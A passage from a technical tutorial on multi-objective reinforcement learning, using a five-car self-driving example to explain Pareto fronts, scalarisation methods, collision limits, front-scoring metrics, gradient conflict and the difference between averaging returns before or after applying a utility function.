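where the sum runs over all states and actions and r_i(s, a) is the average reward on that objective for taking a in s. These visit counts cannot be negative, and they must balance: visits to a state equal the starts in that state plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. With finitely many states and actions, these are finitely many linear conditions, so the possible visit counts form a polytope, and its corners come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. The expected returns are linear in μ. They therefore form a polytope as well, and a deterministic policy sits at every corner.

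Any point in the polytope can also be converted back into a policy. In each state, the probability of an action is its visit count divided by the total count for all actions in that state.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write that for more than a decade researchers thought the set of returns achievable by such policies had an irregular shape. They prove that the set is convex, and note that this also follows from work on constrained decision processes going back to 1983. Roijers and colleagues had themselves cited a 1999 proof that randomising over deterministic policies is enough, so researchers held the misconception for many years after it had been refuted.

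The result assumes a finite number of states and actions and a discounted return, though Qiu and colleagues prove the same for episodes of fixed length. It also assumes that all objectives share the same transition probabilities. Progress and safety scores from the same trip meet this condition, but performance on dry roads and performance on icy roads do not if the car cannot detect which kind of road it is on.

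Grand-Clément illustrates that case with a small example. A task has two versions: in the first, action A earns 1 point and ends the task, and in the second, action B earns 4 points and ends it. Each wrong action leaves the agent where it was and halves the eventual reward. An agent with a memory can try A and, if nothing happens, switch to B, which earns 1 in the first version and 2 in the second. A memoryless agent, which sees only the current state, cannot tell a first attempt from a second. If it tosses a fair coin each time, it averages 0.67 and 2.67, while an agent with a memory could average 0.67 and 3.33. The set of returns that memoryless policies can achieve is no longer convex. Maximising even an equally weighted sum over two such versions is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

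### Policies that no weight selects

Brisk, with progress of 8.8 and a collision rate of 3%, is missing from the table of best policies even though no other car dominates it. Brisk beats Fast only if c is above 60, because it gives up 1.2 units of progress to avoid 2 percentage points of collision risk. It beats Medium only if c is below 40. No value of the penalty c satisfies both conditions. Brisk comes closest to the best score at c = 50, where it scores 7.3 and both Fast and Medium score 7.5.

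This is because an even mixture of Fast and Medium makes 9 units of progress at the same 3% collision rate as Brisk, so it dominates Brisk on average. So does any mixture that uses Fast on 40% to 50% of trips. At 40%, the mixture matches Brisk's progress with a 2.6% collision rate. A later section considers whether an average over trips is the right comparison, given that each passenger rides in only one of the two cars.

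Whether weighted sums miss parts of the Pareto front, as papers on multi-objective learning often claim, depends on which policies the engineer allows.

| Policies allowed | Can positive weights select every Pareto-optimal policy? |
|---|---|
| All randomised policies in a finite decision process | Yes, but policies between two corners share their weights |
| Mixtures of a fixed set of finished policies | Yes, with the same limitation |
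| Deterministic policies only | Not always: Brisk is a counterexample |
| Neural networks of a fixed size | No guarantee |

The first and third rows come from a theorem by Qiu and colleagues. The "yes" depends on convexity. If a set is convex, you can draw a straight line through any Pareto-optimal point with the whole set on one side. The direction perpendicular to that line gives the weights that select the point. Brisk has no such line because it lies below the line from Fast to Medium. If a convex set has a rounded edge, the last point of the front may require a zero weight, but Grand-Clément shows that strictly positive weights always suffice on a polytope, which has flat sides.

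The fourth row follows from the same condition. A network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some policies. One setting of the parameters may drive like Fast and another like Medium, but there may be no setting that reproduces their mixture, so the set of achievable returns may not be convex. An engineer who saves both networks can restore convexity by choosing between them at random before each trip.

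Even where the theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, weights are a poor way to reach a point between two corners. At c = 50, Fast, Medium and all their mixtures score 7.5, so the weighted sum doesn't determine which of them an algorithm returns. At c = 50.001, only Medium is best. Lu and colleagues point out that almost every choice of weights leads to a corner, and that a tiny error in the few exceptions does too. Most learning algorithms also favour deterministic policies, which keeps them at the corners whatever the weights. So although the complaint about weighted sums is mathematically wrong for this class of policies, it is justified in practice.

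Lu and colleagues respond by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward. Each set of weights then has a single best policy, but the bonus also changes what the agent optimises. Chebyshev scalarisation, covered in the next section, can select a chosen point on an edge, or Brisk itself if mixtures are forbidden.

The direct way to get 9 units of progress at 3% collisions is to train Fast with a penalty well below 50, train Medium with a penalty well above 50, and mix the two. The mixed policies have to be neighbours on the front. An even mixture of Fast and Cautious, which are not neighbours, makes 8 units of progress, the same as Medium, but has 2.55% collisions instead of 1%.

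The engineer should also choose between complete policies once per trip, rather than average their action probabilities in every state. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) shows that averaging traces the straight line between two deterministic policies if they differ in a single state. If they differ in more than one, averaging almost always gives a curve, and the result can be worse than choosing one policy per trip. For example, a car that decides at random whether to pull out, and then decides afresh at each moment whether to keep going, may behave like neither of the original policies.

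### Optimistic linear support

A grid of weights wastes most of its training runs and can still miss a policy. Optimistic linear support avoids this by using the results so far to choose each new set of weights. With two objectives, any missing policy that is optimal for some weights must outscore the known policies at a penalty weight where two of them tie, so the method searches at those weights.

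For the five cars, the method starts with a penalty close to zero, which gives Fast, and a very large one, which gives Parked. These two policies tie at c = 200, where both score 0, so the method solves the problem there and finds Medium, which scores 6. Medium ties with Fast at c = 50 and with Parked at c = 800, so the method tries those two penalties next.

The method is called "optimistic" because it first tries the value of c where the best return could exceed that of the known policies by the most. Because the best return is convex in c, its graph cannot rise above the straight line between two known values. The best return is 10 at c = 0 and 6 at c = 200, so at c = 50 it is at most 9. The known policies reach 7.5 there, so the largest possible improvement is 1.5. At c = 800 the best return is at most 6, since a larger penalty cannot raise it. The known policies score 0 there, so the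 return could improve by as much as 6, and the method tries c = 800 first. If the weights were scaled to sum to one, c = 50 would come first, but a complete search finds the same corners in either order.

| Penalty tried | Best policy | Penalties added to the list |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Fast | – |
| Very large | Parked | 200 |
| 200 | Medium | 50 and 800 |
| 800 | Cautious | 222 and 6,000 |
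| 50 | Nothing above 7.5 | – |
| 222 | Nothing above 5.8 | – |
| 6,000 | Nothing above 0 | – |

The search is complete when no penalty on the list yields an improvement. By then it has solved seven single-objective problems to find four policies and confirm that no weight selects a fifth. It never finds Brisk, because another policy scores higher at c = 50. An engineer short of time can stop earlier and still have an upper bound on how much any missing policy could add at each penalty.

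That guarantee requires an exact solver. If each row of the table is a training run of a neural network, "nothing above 7.5" may mean that the run missed a better policy. The upper limits fail too, because they assume that the returns already found are the best possible.

The method is also harder to use with more objectives. According to Li and colleagues, the work of choosing new weights grows with the square of the number of corners, and each corner needs a new single-objective solution. The method also returns only the corners of the front. With two objectives, connecting neighbouring corners with straight lines gives the whole front. With three, such as progress, safety and comfort, the front can have flat faces in some places and only edges in others, so a list of corners is not enough to determine which mixtures belong to it.

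### Exact search between neighbouring policies

Li and colleagues solve a single-objective problem only once and then move along the Pareto front. They prove that two deterministic policies joined by an edge of the polytope almost always differ in just one state's action, so at each corner the search only has to check policies that differ from the current one in a single state. A problem with 8 states and 7 actions has 7⁸, or about 5.8 million, deterministic policies, but each has only 8 × 6 = 48 such neighbours.

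The search proceeds as follows:

1. Choose any strictly positive weights and find the best deterministic policy for them. By the proof at the start of this section it is Pareto-optimal. Put it in a queue.
2. Take a policy from the queue and calculate the expected returns of all policies that differ from it in one state's action. Discard those that another of these neighbours dominates.
3. Construct the smallest convex shape that contains the current policy and the remaining neighbours, and keep the faces that meet at the current policy.
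4. Test whether each face belongs to the Pareto front. If it does, record it and add its new corners to the queue. If it does not, test the smaller faces and edges that make up its border.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

The test in step 4 also uses weights. Each flat side of the polytope has an outward direction perpendicular to it. A face is on the front if the outward directions of the sides that meet there can be combined, using nonnegative multipliers, into a vector whose components are all positive. With those components as weights, every policy on the face is optimal, so the sufficiency proof applies to the whole face.

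For example, suppose the five cars are one car with five settings, and the only decision is which setting to use for the trip. This decision process has a single state and five actions, so every policy is a neighbour of every other. At c = 100, the search starts from Medium. None of its four neighbours dominates another, so the search keeps all four. Two edges meet at Medium, one leading to Fast and one to Cautious. Their outward directions correspond to c = 50 and c = 222, which are both positive, so Fast and Cautious join the queue.

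One edge from Fast leads back to Medium and the other leads to Parked. The edge to Parked runs along the underside of the polygon and its outward direction is negative, so the search rejects it. The edge from Cautious to Parked passes the test with c = 6,000. Parked leads to no new policies, and the search ends after four rounds with the complete front. Brisk lies inside the polygon and never enters the queue.

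Two further results ensure that the search finds the whole front in larger problems. First, if the front has more than one corner, each corner is connected to another by an edge on the front, because a corner without such an edge would dominate every other policy. Second, constructing the faces that meet at a corner from only the neighbouring policies gives the same faces as constructing them from all policies.

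In tests with three objectives, 5 or 8 states and 5 to 7 actions, the search found every face of the true front. The comparison method, which builds the convex shape from all non-dominated deterministic policies, took exponentially longer as the number of actions grew. Li and colleagues also compared their search with optimistic linear support on problems with four objectives. Both were quick on the smallest problems, but optimistic linear support slowed down much more as the problems grew.

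These are tiny problems, and the advantage may not carry over to big ones. The search replaces repeated optimisation with repeated evaluation, and the number of neighbouring policies it evaluates in each round grows with the number of states. With a million states and 7 actions, it would evaluate 6 million policies in one round.

The guarantee also requires finitely many states and actions, a discounted return, fully known transition probabilities and rewards, and some chance of starting in each state. "Almost always" means that if the transition probabilities and rewards were drawn at random, the exceptions would have probability zero. A problem designed by hand can still be an exception. For example, if a car faces the same trade-off between progress and risk at two junctions, the two corresponding edges can line up into one, and the policies at its ends then differ in two states.

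Real driving meets few of these conditions, since positions and speeds are continuous and nobody knows exactly how other drivers behave. The exact search is mainly useful to the engineer on a simplified model, such as a grid of a few speeds and gaps at one intersection. The engineer can use it to find the true front for that model, then compare the front with what a learning algorithm finds on the same model.

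### Tasks that never end

Some tasks, such as running a taxi fleet around the clock, have no natural end and are judged by the average reward or cost per step over a very long time. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) extends the geometric results to this case. It minimizes costs instead of maximizing rewards, and it replaces the visit counts in the discounted proof with the long-run share of time spent in each state and action.

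The achievable averages again form a convex polytope with deterministic policies at its corners, and the front is a connected surface of flat pieces on its boundary. The states and actions must be finite, and each policy must have a single group of states that it eventually settles into and keeps revisiting, wherever it starts. This second condition, called unichain, replaces the requirement that every state be a possible start. It rules out a task in which the taxi can get stuck for good in either of two separate districts.

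Luo and Pappas also give a formula for reaching a point between two neighbouring policies without a draw at the start of a trip, which a task without trips does not offer. Suppose the policies differ only in state i, and the aim is an average that gives the first policy a share b and the second a share 1 − b. In state i, the agent should take the first policy's action with probability

α = bν₁ / (bν₁ + (1 − b)ν₂)

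where ν₁ and ν₂ are the shares of time that the two policies spend in state i. If the first policy is there 2% of the time and the second 6%, an even mixture requires α = 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. A fair coin would give the first policy too much influence.

Two Pareto-optimal policies can differ in only one state without being neighbours on the front. Luo and Pappas state that the edge between two adjacent Pareto-optimal policies always lies on the front, but they define adjacency by shares of time, and the car with five settings is a counterexample under that definition. Fast and Cautious are both Pareto-optimal and differ in the car's only state, yet Medium beats an even mixture of the two. Li and colleagues' outward-direction test rejects such an edge.

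With K objectives, a mixture of at most K deterministic policies can reach any point on the front, so two policies are enough for progress and safety. Luo and Pappas apply the theory to scheduling when a sensor should spend energy to send measurements over an unreliable radio link. The policy at each corner of the front is a threshold rule for when to transmit, which lets them calculate the entire front without solving any decision processes.

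## Using limits, other scalarisations and adjustable policies

Suppose a fleet owner wants the fastest car that crashes on at most 2% of its trips. Writing this limit into the problem is simpler than trying to meet it with a fixed penalty. The best policy's collision rate drops from 5% to 1% as the penalty c passes 50, so a search over penalties yields either a car that exceeds the limit or one that is slower than the limit requires.

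### A limit on collisions

A constrained Markov decision process has the usual states, actions and rewards, plus a cost, which counts undesirable behaviour separately, and a budget, which caps the expected cost per episode. There can be several costs, each with its own budget. For the car, the problem is

maximise E[P] subject to E[K] ≤ d

where P is again progress, K again marks a trip with a collision, and d is the budget, here 0.02.

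Of the five policies, Medium is the fastest that meets the limit, with progress of 8, but a mixture can do better. If a share x of trips uses Fast and the rest use Medium, the collision rate is 0.05x + 0.01(1 − x), which reaches the 2% limit at x = 1/4. Using Fast for one trip in four gives progress of 8.5. An even mixture of Brisk and Medium also has a 2% collision rate, but its progress is only 8.4.

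The usual way to solve such a problem is to move the limit into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[P] − λ(E[K] − d)

The number λ, which is never negative, is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises L is the one that maximises E[P] − λE[K]. That is the familiar weighted sum with λ as the collision penalty. The difference is that training finds this weight, by repeating three steps:

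1. Improve the policy for the current λ.
2. Run it and measure its collision rate, p̂.
3. Replace λ with λ + η(p̂ − d), or with zero if that is negative. The step size η sets how fast λ moves.

This example uses η = 100, starts λ at 49.5, and assumes that each round finds the best policy and measures it exactly. At 49.5 the best policy is Fast, whose collision rate is 3 percentage points over budget, so λ rises to 52.5. Medium is now best and is 1 point under budget, so λ falls to 51.5, then 50.5, then 49.5, where Fast is best again. Each cycle trains Fast once and Medium three times, which is the optimal mixture. But an engineer who keeps only the last network gets Fast or Medium, depending on when training stops. To get the mixture, the engineer has to save both.

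The multiplier also measures how much progress the fleet gains from a looser collision limit. At λ = 50, permitting one more percentage point of collisions adds 0.5 units of progress, which is consistent with the 9 units that an even mixture of Fast and Medium makes at a 3% collision rate. The fleet's owner can use this rate of exchange to reconsider the limit.

For any λ, the highest value of L is an upper bound on the progress that any policy can make within the budget. The bound is 8.8 at λ = 40, 8.6 at λ = 60 and lowest at λ = 50, where it is 8.5. The mixture reaches 8.5 because mixing makes the set of achievable returns convex. If the owner insists on using just one of the five cars for every trip, the best choice within the budget is Medium, which makes progress of 8. This is 0.5 below the lowest bound that any multiplier gives.

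A limit suits people who can say how many collisions are tolerable but not what a collision is worth in kilometres. It also still works if the units change. If the engineer starts to measure progress in metres, λ adjusts during training, whereas someone would have to correct a fixed penalty by hand. But a car that crashes on 0.1% of trips isn't rewarded for being safer than one that crashes on 2%. And if no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps rising and training never settles.

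The standard limit applies to the average over all trips. With the mixture, a quarter of the passengers ride in a car that crashes on 5% of trips. If a quarter of trips are wet, a single car could also meet the limit by crashing on 0.5% of dry trips and 6.5% of wet ones. If a trip can include several collisions, a limit of 0.02 collisions per trip on average would permit one trip in 500 to have ten. Limits on the tail address such cases and are covered in a later section.

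Discounting loosens a limit just as it weakens a penalty. With γ = 0.99, a crash at the end of a 200-step trip counts as only 0.135 of a crash, so a discounted budget of 0.02 permits such crashes on almost 15% of trips.

An engineer who already has several Pareto-optimal policies may not need a multiplier. Hu and Luo (2024) point out in *PA2D-MORL* that one can instead pick the policies that satisfy the safety constraint. This is convenient if the limit may change later, but it takes more training at the start.

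### Distance from a target

Brisk, with progress of 8.8 and a 3% collision rate, wins under no collision penalty. Chebyshev scalarisation (also spelled Tchebycheff) can select it. The engineer names a target point z that is at least as good on every objective as anything achievable, and then minimises the largest weighted shortfall from it:

max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ)

For the five cars, the target can be 10 units of progress and no collisions. With a weight of 1 on progress and 40 on the collision rate, the shortfalls are as follows.

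| Policy | Progress shortfall | Collision shortfall × 40 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Brisk | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Medium | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Cautious | 4.0 | 0.04 | 4.0 |
| Parked | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

Brisk wins for any collision weight between 24 and about 67. Only the worse of a car's two shortfalls counts here, so Fast's perfect progress can't make up for its collisions as it can in a weighted sum. This favours a car that is moderately good at both making progress and avoiding collisions.

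If the engineer allows mixtures, the same weights instead select a mixture of Fast and Medium that uses Fast on 44% of trips. A collision weight of 75 selects the one-to-three mixture, which exactly meets the 2% limit. No collision penalty can make any of these mixtures the only optimal choice.

The choice of target matters as much as the weights. If the engineer had set the target at 12 units of progress, Fast would have won the comparison in the table. In most real tasks nobody knows the best achievable value of each objective, so the program has to estimate the target from its own results, and the estimate changes during training.

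Scoring by the largest shortfall also ignores all the other shortfalls. A new car with Brisk's progress of 8.8 but a collision rate of 2% would dominate Brisk, yet both would score 1.2 because their largest shortfall, in progress, is the same. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, cite the general result that for any weakly Pareto-optimal solution, some choice of weights selects it, and that such a solution may still be dominated.

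A smooth variant removes these ties. It replaces the maximum with

τ log(Σ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ)/τ))

where τ is a positive smoothing parameter. As τ approaches zero, the formula approaches the maximum. When τ is large, it ranks policies like a weighted sum. At τ = 0.1 the new car scores 1.20 and Brisk 1.27, so the better car wins. At τ = 10 Fast beats Brisk again, as it does under the weighted sum.

Smoothing also makes training easier. With the hard maximum, only the objective that is furthest behind affects the update, and the direction of training can jump when a different objective falls furthest behind. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, warn that a very small τ has nearly the same effect, and that a network can lose what it has learned about an objective that doesn't affect its updates for a while. For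 Medium, with shortfalls of 2.0 and 0.4, the collision term gets 17% of the weight in the update at τ = 1 and about a ten-millionth at τ = 0.1.

*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) turns the smooth form into a sequence of ordinary weighted sums. Each round computes new weights from the current shortfalls, then improves the policy for those weights while keeping it close to the previous one. For the cars at τ = 1, the collision penalty is 296 when the current policy is Fast and only 8 when it is Medium. The updates therefore move Fast towards safety and Medium towards speed, and these effects balance at a mixture that uses Fast on 51% of trips, where the penalty is exactly 50.

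They prove that, for discounted tasks with finitely many states and actions, every set of positive weights has a single best vector of returns, which changes gradually with the weights. In a test with 4 states, 2 actions and 100 sets of weights, weighted sums found only the corners of the front, while the smooth form also covered the areas between them. The proof does not extend to neural networks.

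### Strict priorities

Some engineers prefer to rank the objectives instead of assigning them weights. A strict priority ordering, or lexicographic ordering, picks the policies that do best on the most important objective and uses the next objective only to break ties.

With safety first, this rule picks Parked. Parked is the only car with a collision rate of exactly zero, so there is no tie for progress to break. With progress first, the rule picks Fast, whatever its collision rate. Measured averages almost never tie exactly, so in practice the rule tends to ignore every objective below the top one.

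The usual fix is a threshold. If the engineer treats all collision rates up to 2% as equally good, Medium, Cautious and Parked tie on safety and Medium wins on progress. The constrained problem gives the same answer when mixtures are forbidden. If no car meets the threshold, the constrained problem has no solution, but the ordering still returns the safest car. Thresholds are therefore useful when some order of importance is beyond dispute and the car must do something in every case.

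### One network for many weights

The methods so far need a new training run or a stored set of policies to handle a change in the weights. A single network can instead take the weights as an extra input, so a user can change the car's behaviour without retraining.

*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training procedure. Before each episode, the program draws a set of weights at random. The network takes these weights and the state as input and chooses actions, and training improves its performance under those weights. Similar weights usually call for similar behaviour, so what the network learns for one set helps with others. If the program stores the reward terms separately, it can reuse a trip driven under one set of weights to train the network for another.

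Drawing weights uniformly at random has the same flaw as using an evenly spaced grid. Fast is the right policy in 98% of episodes, so the network gets little training in driving like Cautious. A network also tends to blur the abrupt switch between the two at c = 50. Kubo and colleagues prove that the smooth Chebyshev form gives a gradual response, which is a reason to use it here.

Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained an adjustable driving policy in the CARLA simulator. The user sets four weights, for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness. A fifth part of the reward is fixed and covers collisions, lane keeping and progress along the route. The network receives a camera image in which the simulator has labelled each pixel as road, vehicle and so on.

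The weights clearly had the intended effect. On one turn at a T-junction, the car reached 4.1 m/s with all the weight on speed and averaged about 2 m/s with all the weight on comfort. Peak sideways acceleration was 4.2 m/s² in the aggressive setting and 0.9 m/s² in the comfortable one. Over 480 further episodes, a higher comfort weight made the ride significantly smoother.

For the main evaluation, the researchers trained ten agents from different seeds and ran each on seven routes with 540 sets of weights. The agents completed 57% of the route on average. Their mean driving score, which lowers route completion for collisions and other violations, was 42 out of 100. Surmann and colleagues describe collision avoidance as robust across preferences, but they report collision rates only as averages over all the weights. An agent could crash several times as often with an aggressive setting as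 with a comfortable one, and these averages would not show it.

Fixing the collision weight does not stop passengers from accepting more collisions in exchange for speed, because the behaviour depends on the ratio between the weights. Suppose a car has a fixed collision penalty of 60 and lets the passenger double the weight on progress. Relative to progress, the penalty halves to 30, and the best policy changes from Medium to Fast. If passengers should not be able to make this trade, the engineer needs a limit that holds at every setting and has to test it at each one.

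### Scoring a whole front

An adjustable policy produces a set of results, so researchers need a way to score the whole set. Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, say that a good approximate front lies close to the true one and offers a wide range of trade-offs. The two most common scores each combine these qualities in one number.

Hypervolume is the size of the region that the policies dominate, measured from a reference point that is worse than all of them. With two objectives it is an area. Take zero progress and a 10% collision rate as the reference. Fast then covers a rectangle 10 units wide and 5 percentage points high, Medium one of 8 by 9, and Cautious one of 6 by 9.9. Counting overlaps once, the area is

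6 × 9.9 + 2 × 9 + 2 × 5 = 87.4

Brisk would add 1.6, and Parked adds nothing because its rectangle has no width.

The choice of reference point affects how much each policy adds to the hypervolume. With a reference of 10% collisions, removing Fast lowers the hypervolume by 10 and removing Cautious lowers it by 5.4. With a reference of 6%, removing Fast lowers it by only 2, while removing Cautious still lowers it by 5.4. Hypervolume can also rise when a safe option is lost. If an engineer discards Cautious, the safest car that moves, and replaces Fast with a car that makes 12 units of progress at the same 5% collision rate, the hypervolume with the 10% reference rises from 87.4 to 92.

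Expected utility is the average score that possible users would get from a set of policies if each used the policy that scores best under their own weights. Suppose three equally common kinds of user have collision penalties of 20, 100 and 1,000. Their best cars are Fast, Medium and Cautious, which give them scores of 9, 7 and 5, so the expected utility is 7. Without Cautious, the third kind of user would do best with Parked, which scores 0, and the average would fall to 5.33.

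This score is easier to interpret, but it depends on who the users are. If 98% of them have a penalty of 20 and 1% have each of the other two penalties, removing Cautious lowers the average by only 0.05. Brisk adds nothing to the score as long as utility is a weighted sum.

Both scores treat the results as an unordered set, so they don't measure whether an adjustable policy follows the user's request. A network that drives like Fast when the user asks for caution, and like Cautious when the user asks for speed, gets the same scores as one that responds correctly. Short tests also inflate both scores. If Medium happens to finish its test trips without a collision, it enters the front as if it never crashed.

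Experiments by Kubo and colleagues show that an improvement can look larger on one of the two scores than on the other. They compared six methods on eight benchmark tasks with discrete actions, using eight seeds per task, and ranked the methods on each task. On hypervolume, their network had an average rank of 1.75, against 4.25 for a weighted sum. On expected utility, the ranks were 3.12 and 3.88, with overlapping confidence intervals. Their method seems to fill in the front better, but the gain for users with linear preferences is uncertain. Ranks also don't measure how large the differences between methods are.

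### When reward terms pull in different directions

When any network learns from several reward terms, their gradients can conflict. The gradient of a reward term is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises that term's expected return fastest. Two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative, so a small step along one lowers the expected return on the other.

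In a network with only two parameters, the gradient for progress might be (4, 0) and the one for safety (−1, 1), so their inner product is −4. Their sum is (3, 1), and a small step in that direction makes the car faster but less safe.

Gradient projection removes the conflicting part. It changes a gradient g so that it no longer opposes another gradient h:

g − (g·h / h·h) h

The engineer can apply this to one gradient or to both before adding them. The table gives the resulting changes for a small step, up to a common factor.

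| Gradient to project | Direction of the update | Change in progress | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (3, 1) | +12 | −2 |
| Progress | (1, 3) | +4 | +2 |
| Safety | (4, 1) | +16 | −3 |
| Both | (2, 3) | +8 | +1 |

Hu and Luo instead compute the weights directly, choosing those that give the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Here the weights are 0.23 for progress and 0.77 for safety, and a step in the resulting direction improves both by the same amount. If the shortest average is zero, no small step improves every objective, and researchers call the policy Pareto-stationary. Every Pareto-optimal policy meets this condition, but a policy that is not Pareto-optimal can meet it too. The method also does not account for the user's preferences, so Hairi and colleagues combine it with Chebyshev weights.

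Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) add a priority rule in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*. They divide the reward terms into task terms, such as reaching a goal, and regularisers, such as penalties for high motor torque. When a task term conflicts with a regulariser, the method changes only the regulariser's gradient. When two terms of the same kind conflict, it treats them symmetrically.

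They compared this method with PPO, a standard training algorithm, on 13 simulated robot tasks with ten seeds per task. It earned a higher total reward on 10 of them, by 4.6% on average, but two tasks account for almost 90% of that average, and the median gain was 1%. Five of the differences were statistically significant, one of them in favour of PPO. The gains were larger on tasks with more conflict (rank correlation 0.74), which fits the explanation that conflict limits PPO's performance. The extra computation lengthened training by up to 54%.

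The priority rule made little difference on these tasks, where a version without it gained 4.8%. It mattered more on two tasks to which the researchers had added objectives. For a running humanoid, the full method beat PPO by 80% and the version without priorities by 31%. On a throwing task, the full method did 3% better than PPO, while the version without priorities did 65% worse.

An engineer who uses this rule for a car should decide carefully whether to treat the collision penalty as a regulariser. If it is treated as one, the update favours progress, as in the third row of the table, and the car becomes less safe than under the plain sum. Munn and colleagues also judge the methods by total reward, so their results do not show which terms improved.

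Murillo-González and colleagues combined gradient projection with the smooth Chebyshev form. Their robot searches an area for objects while trying to cover the ground and limit its exposure. During training, the program lowers τ over time but raises it when many pairs of gradients conflict. With eight sets of weights and five seeds, the method reached a hypervolume of 0.291, compared with 0.199 for a weighted sum and 0.122 for the hard Chebyshev form.

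The automatic adjustment of τ probably contributed little to this. With everything else unchanged, a fixed τ of 5 reached a hypervolume of 0.290, and a version that ignored conflicts when setting τ reached 0.295. Without projection, the hypervolume fell to 0.187, below that of the weighted sum. At least for this task, how the program combined the gradients mattered more than the exact shape of the scalarisation.

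### Several rewards for language-model agents

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models that call tools such as search engines, and they want correct answers that use few tool calls. A common training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Adding the rewards before this step can hide how much better one answer is than another. Suppose a group has two answers, and each can earn one point for being correct and one for using few tools. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one point, the normalised rewards are −1 and +1. They are the same if the other answer earns both points, so the model gets no stronger signal for doing both things well. Normalising each reward separately and then adding gives −2 and +2 in the second case. But separate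 normalisation also gives a trivial difference in one reward the same weight as a large difference in another. In robotics, Munn and colleagues therefore centre each term separately but divide all of them by one common scale.

*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a ranking in the second stage of training. Answers that no other answer in the group dominates get rank 1, those that only rank-1 answers dominate get rank 2, and so on. A better rank always earns more credit, and the developer's weights only adjust the credit within a rank. Suppose a group contains a correct answer with one tool call, a correct one with three, a wrong one with one and a wrong one with three. The first gets rank 1 and the last gets rank 3. The correct answer with three calls and the wrong answer with one share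 rank 2, so only the weights separate them. Ranking the five cars this way would put all of them in rank 1, including Parked. On mathematics problems and questions that require several searches, Li, Qian and colleagues report better combinations of accuracy and tool use than with fixed weights. Their convergence proof guarantees only a policy that no small step can improve on both accuracy and tool use at once.

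## Deciding whether to average before or after judging outcomes

On average, an even mixture of Fast and Medium dominates Brisk, with 9 units of progress per trip against 8.8. But each trip in the mixture covers either 10 units or 8, so a passenger who needs at least 8.5 should prefer Brisk.

To judge outcomes, the engineer needs a utility function u, which turns a combination of objective values, such as progress and collisions, into one number for how good that combination is to the person deciding. Let G be the vector of an episode's returns on the separate objectives. Applying the utility function to the average outcome gives the scalarised expected returns, or SER:

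u(E[G])

Applying it to the outcome of each episode and then averaging gives the expected scalarised returns, or ESR:

E[u(G)]

If u is a weighted sum, the order makes no difference. For the driving reward,

u(E[G]) = E[P] − cE[K] = E[P − cK] = E[u(G)]

A fixed collision penalty therefore ranks policies the same way under both criteria. With other utility functions, the two criteria can rank policies differently. The Chebyshev shortfalls and the 2% collision limit in the previous section both use averages, as SER does.

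### A minimum of 8.5 units per trip

Suppose the passengers will miss their train unless the car makes at least 8.5 units of progress. The fleet's owner gives 10 points to a trip that meets this requirement, adds nothing for further progress and subtracts 100 for a collision. The table compares three of the cars and two mixtures.

| Policy | Average progress | Trips with at least 8.5 | Collision rate | SER | ESR |
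|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 100% | 5% | 5 | 5 |
| Brisk | 8.8 | 100% | 3% | 7 | 7 |
| Medium | 8 | 0% | 1% | −1 | −1 |
| Half Fast, half Medium | 9 | 50% | 3% | 7 | 2 |
| One quarter Fast, the rest Medium | 8.5 | 25% | 2% | 8 | 0.5 |

Under SER, the one-quarter mixture is best, although three in four passengers miss their train. The even mixture's average of 9 meets the requirement, so it ties with Brisk. Under ESR, Brisk is clearly best, even though it can't be selected by setting a collision penalty.

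The two criteria agree on each single car only because, in the example, every car makes the same progress on every trip. On real roads, progress varies with traffic, so the criteria can also disagree about a single policy.

Roijers and colleagues give a starker example. An agent can choose a gamble that gives rewards of (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, or a safe action that always gives (1, 1). The utility is the product of the two objectives. If each reward counts once, the gamble's average reward is (1.5, 1.5), which has a utility of 2.25, compared with 1 for the safe action. But every episode of the gamble has a utility of 0, so under ESR the safe action is better, with an expected utility of 1.

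Judging each outcome before averaging (ESR) makes an agent cautious only if the utility function favours caution. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) uses the utility x₁² + x₂², which favours extremes. A steady lottery returns (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability, while a long shot returns (1, 3) nine times in ten and (10, 2) otherwise. Averaging first (SER) gives the steady lottery the higher utility, 18 to 12.02. ESR gives the long shot the higher utility, 19.4 to 19, because squaring makes the rare 10 count heavily.

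### When each criterion fits

Medicine is the standard example for ESR. Roijers and colleagues describe a system that recommends drugs and must weigh symptom relief against side effects. A policy could give one patient strong relief with severe side effects and the next patient little relief with few side effects. The averages might look excellent even though both patients would probably be unhappy with their treatment.

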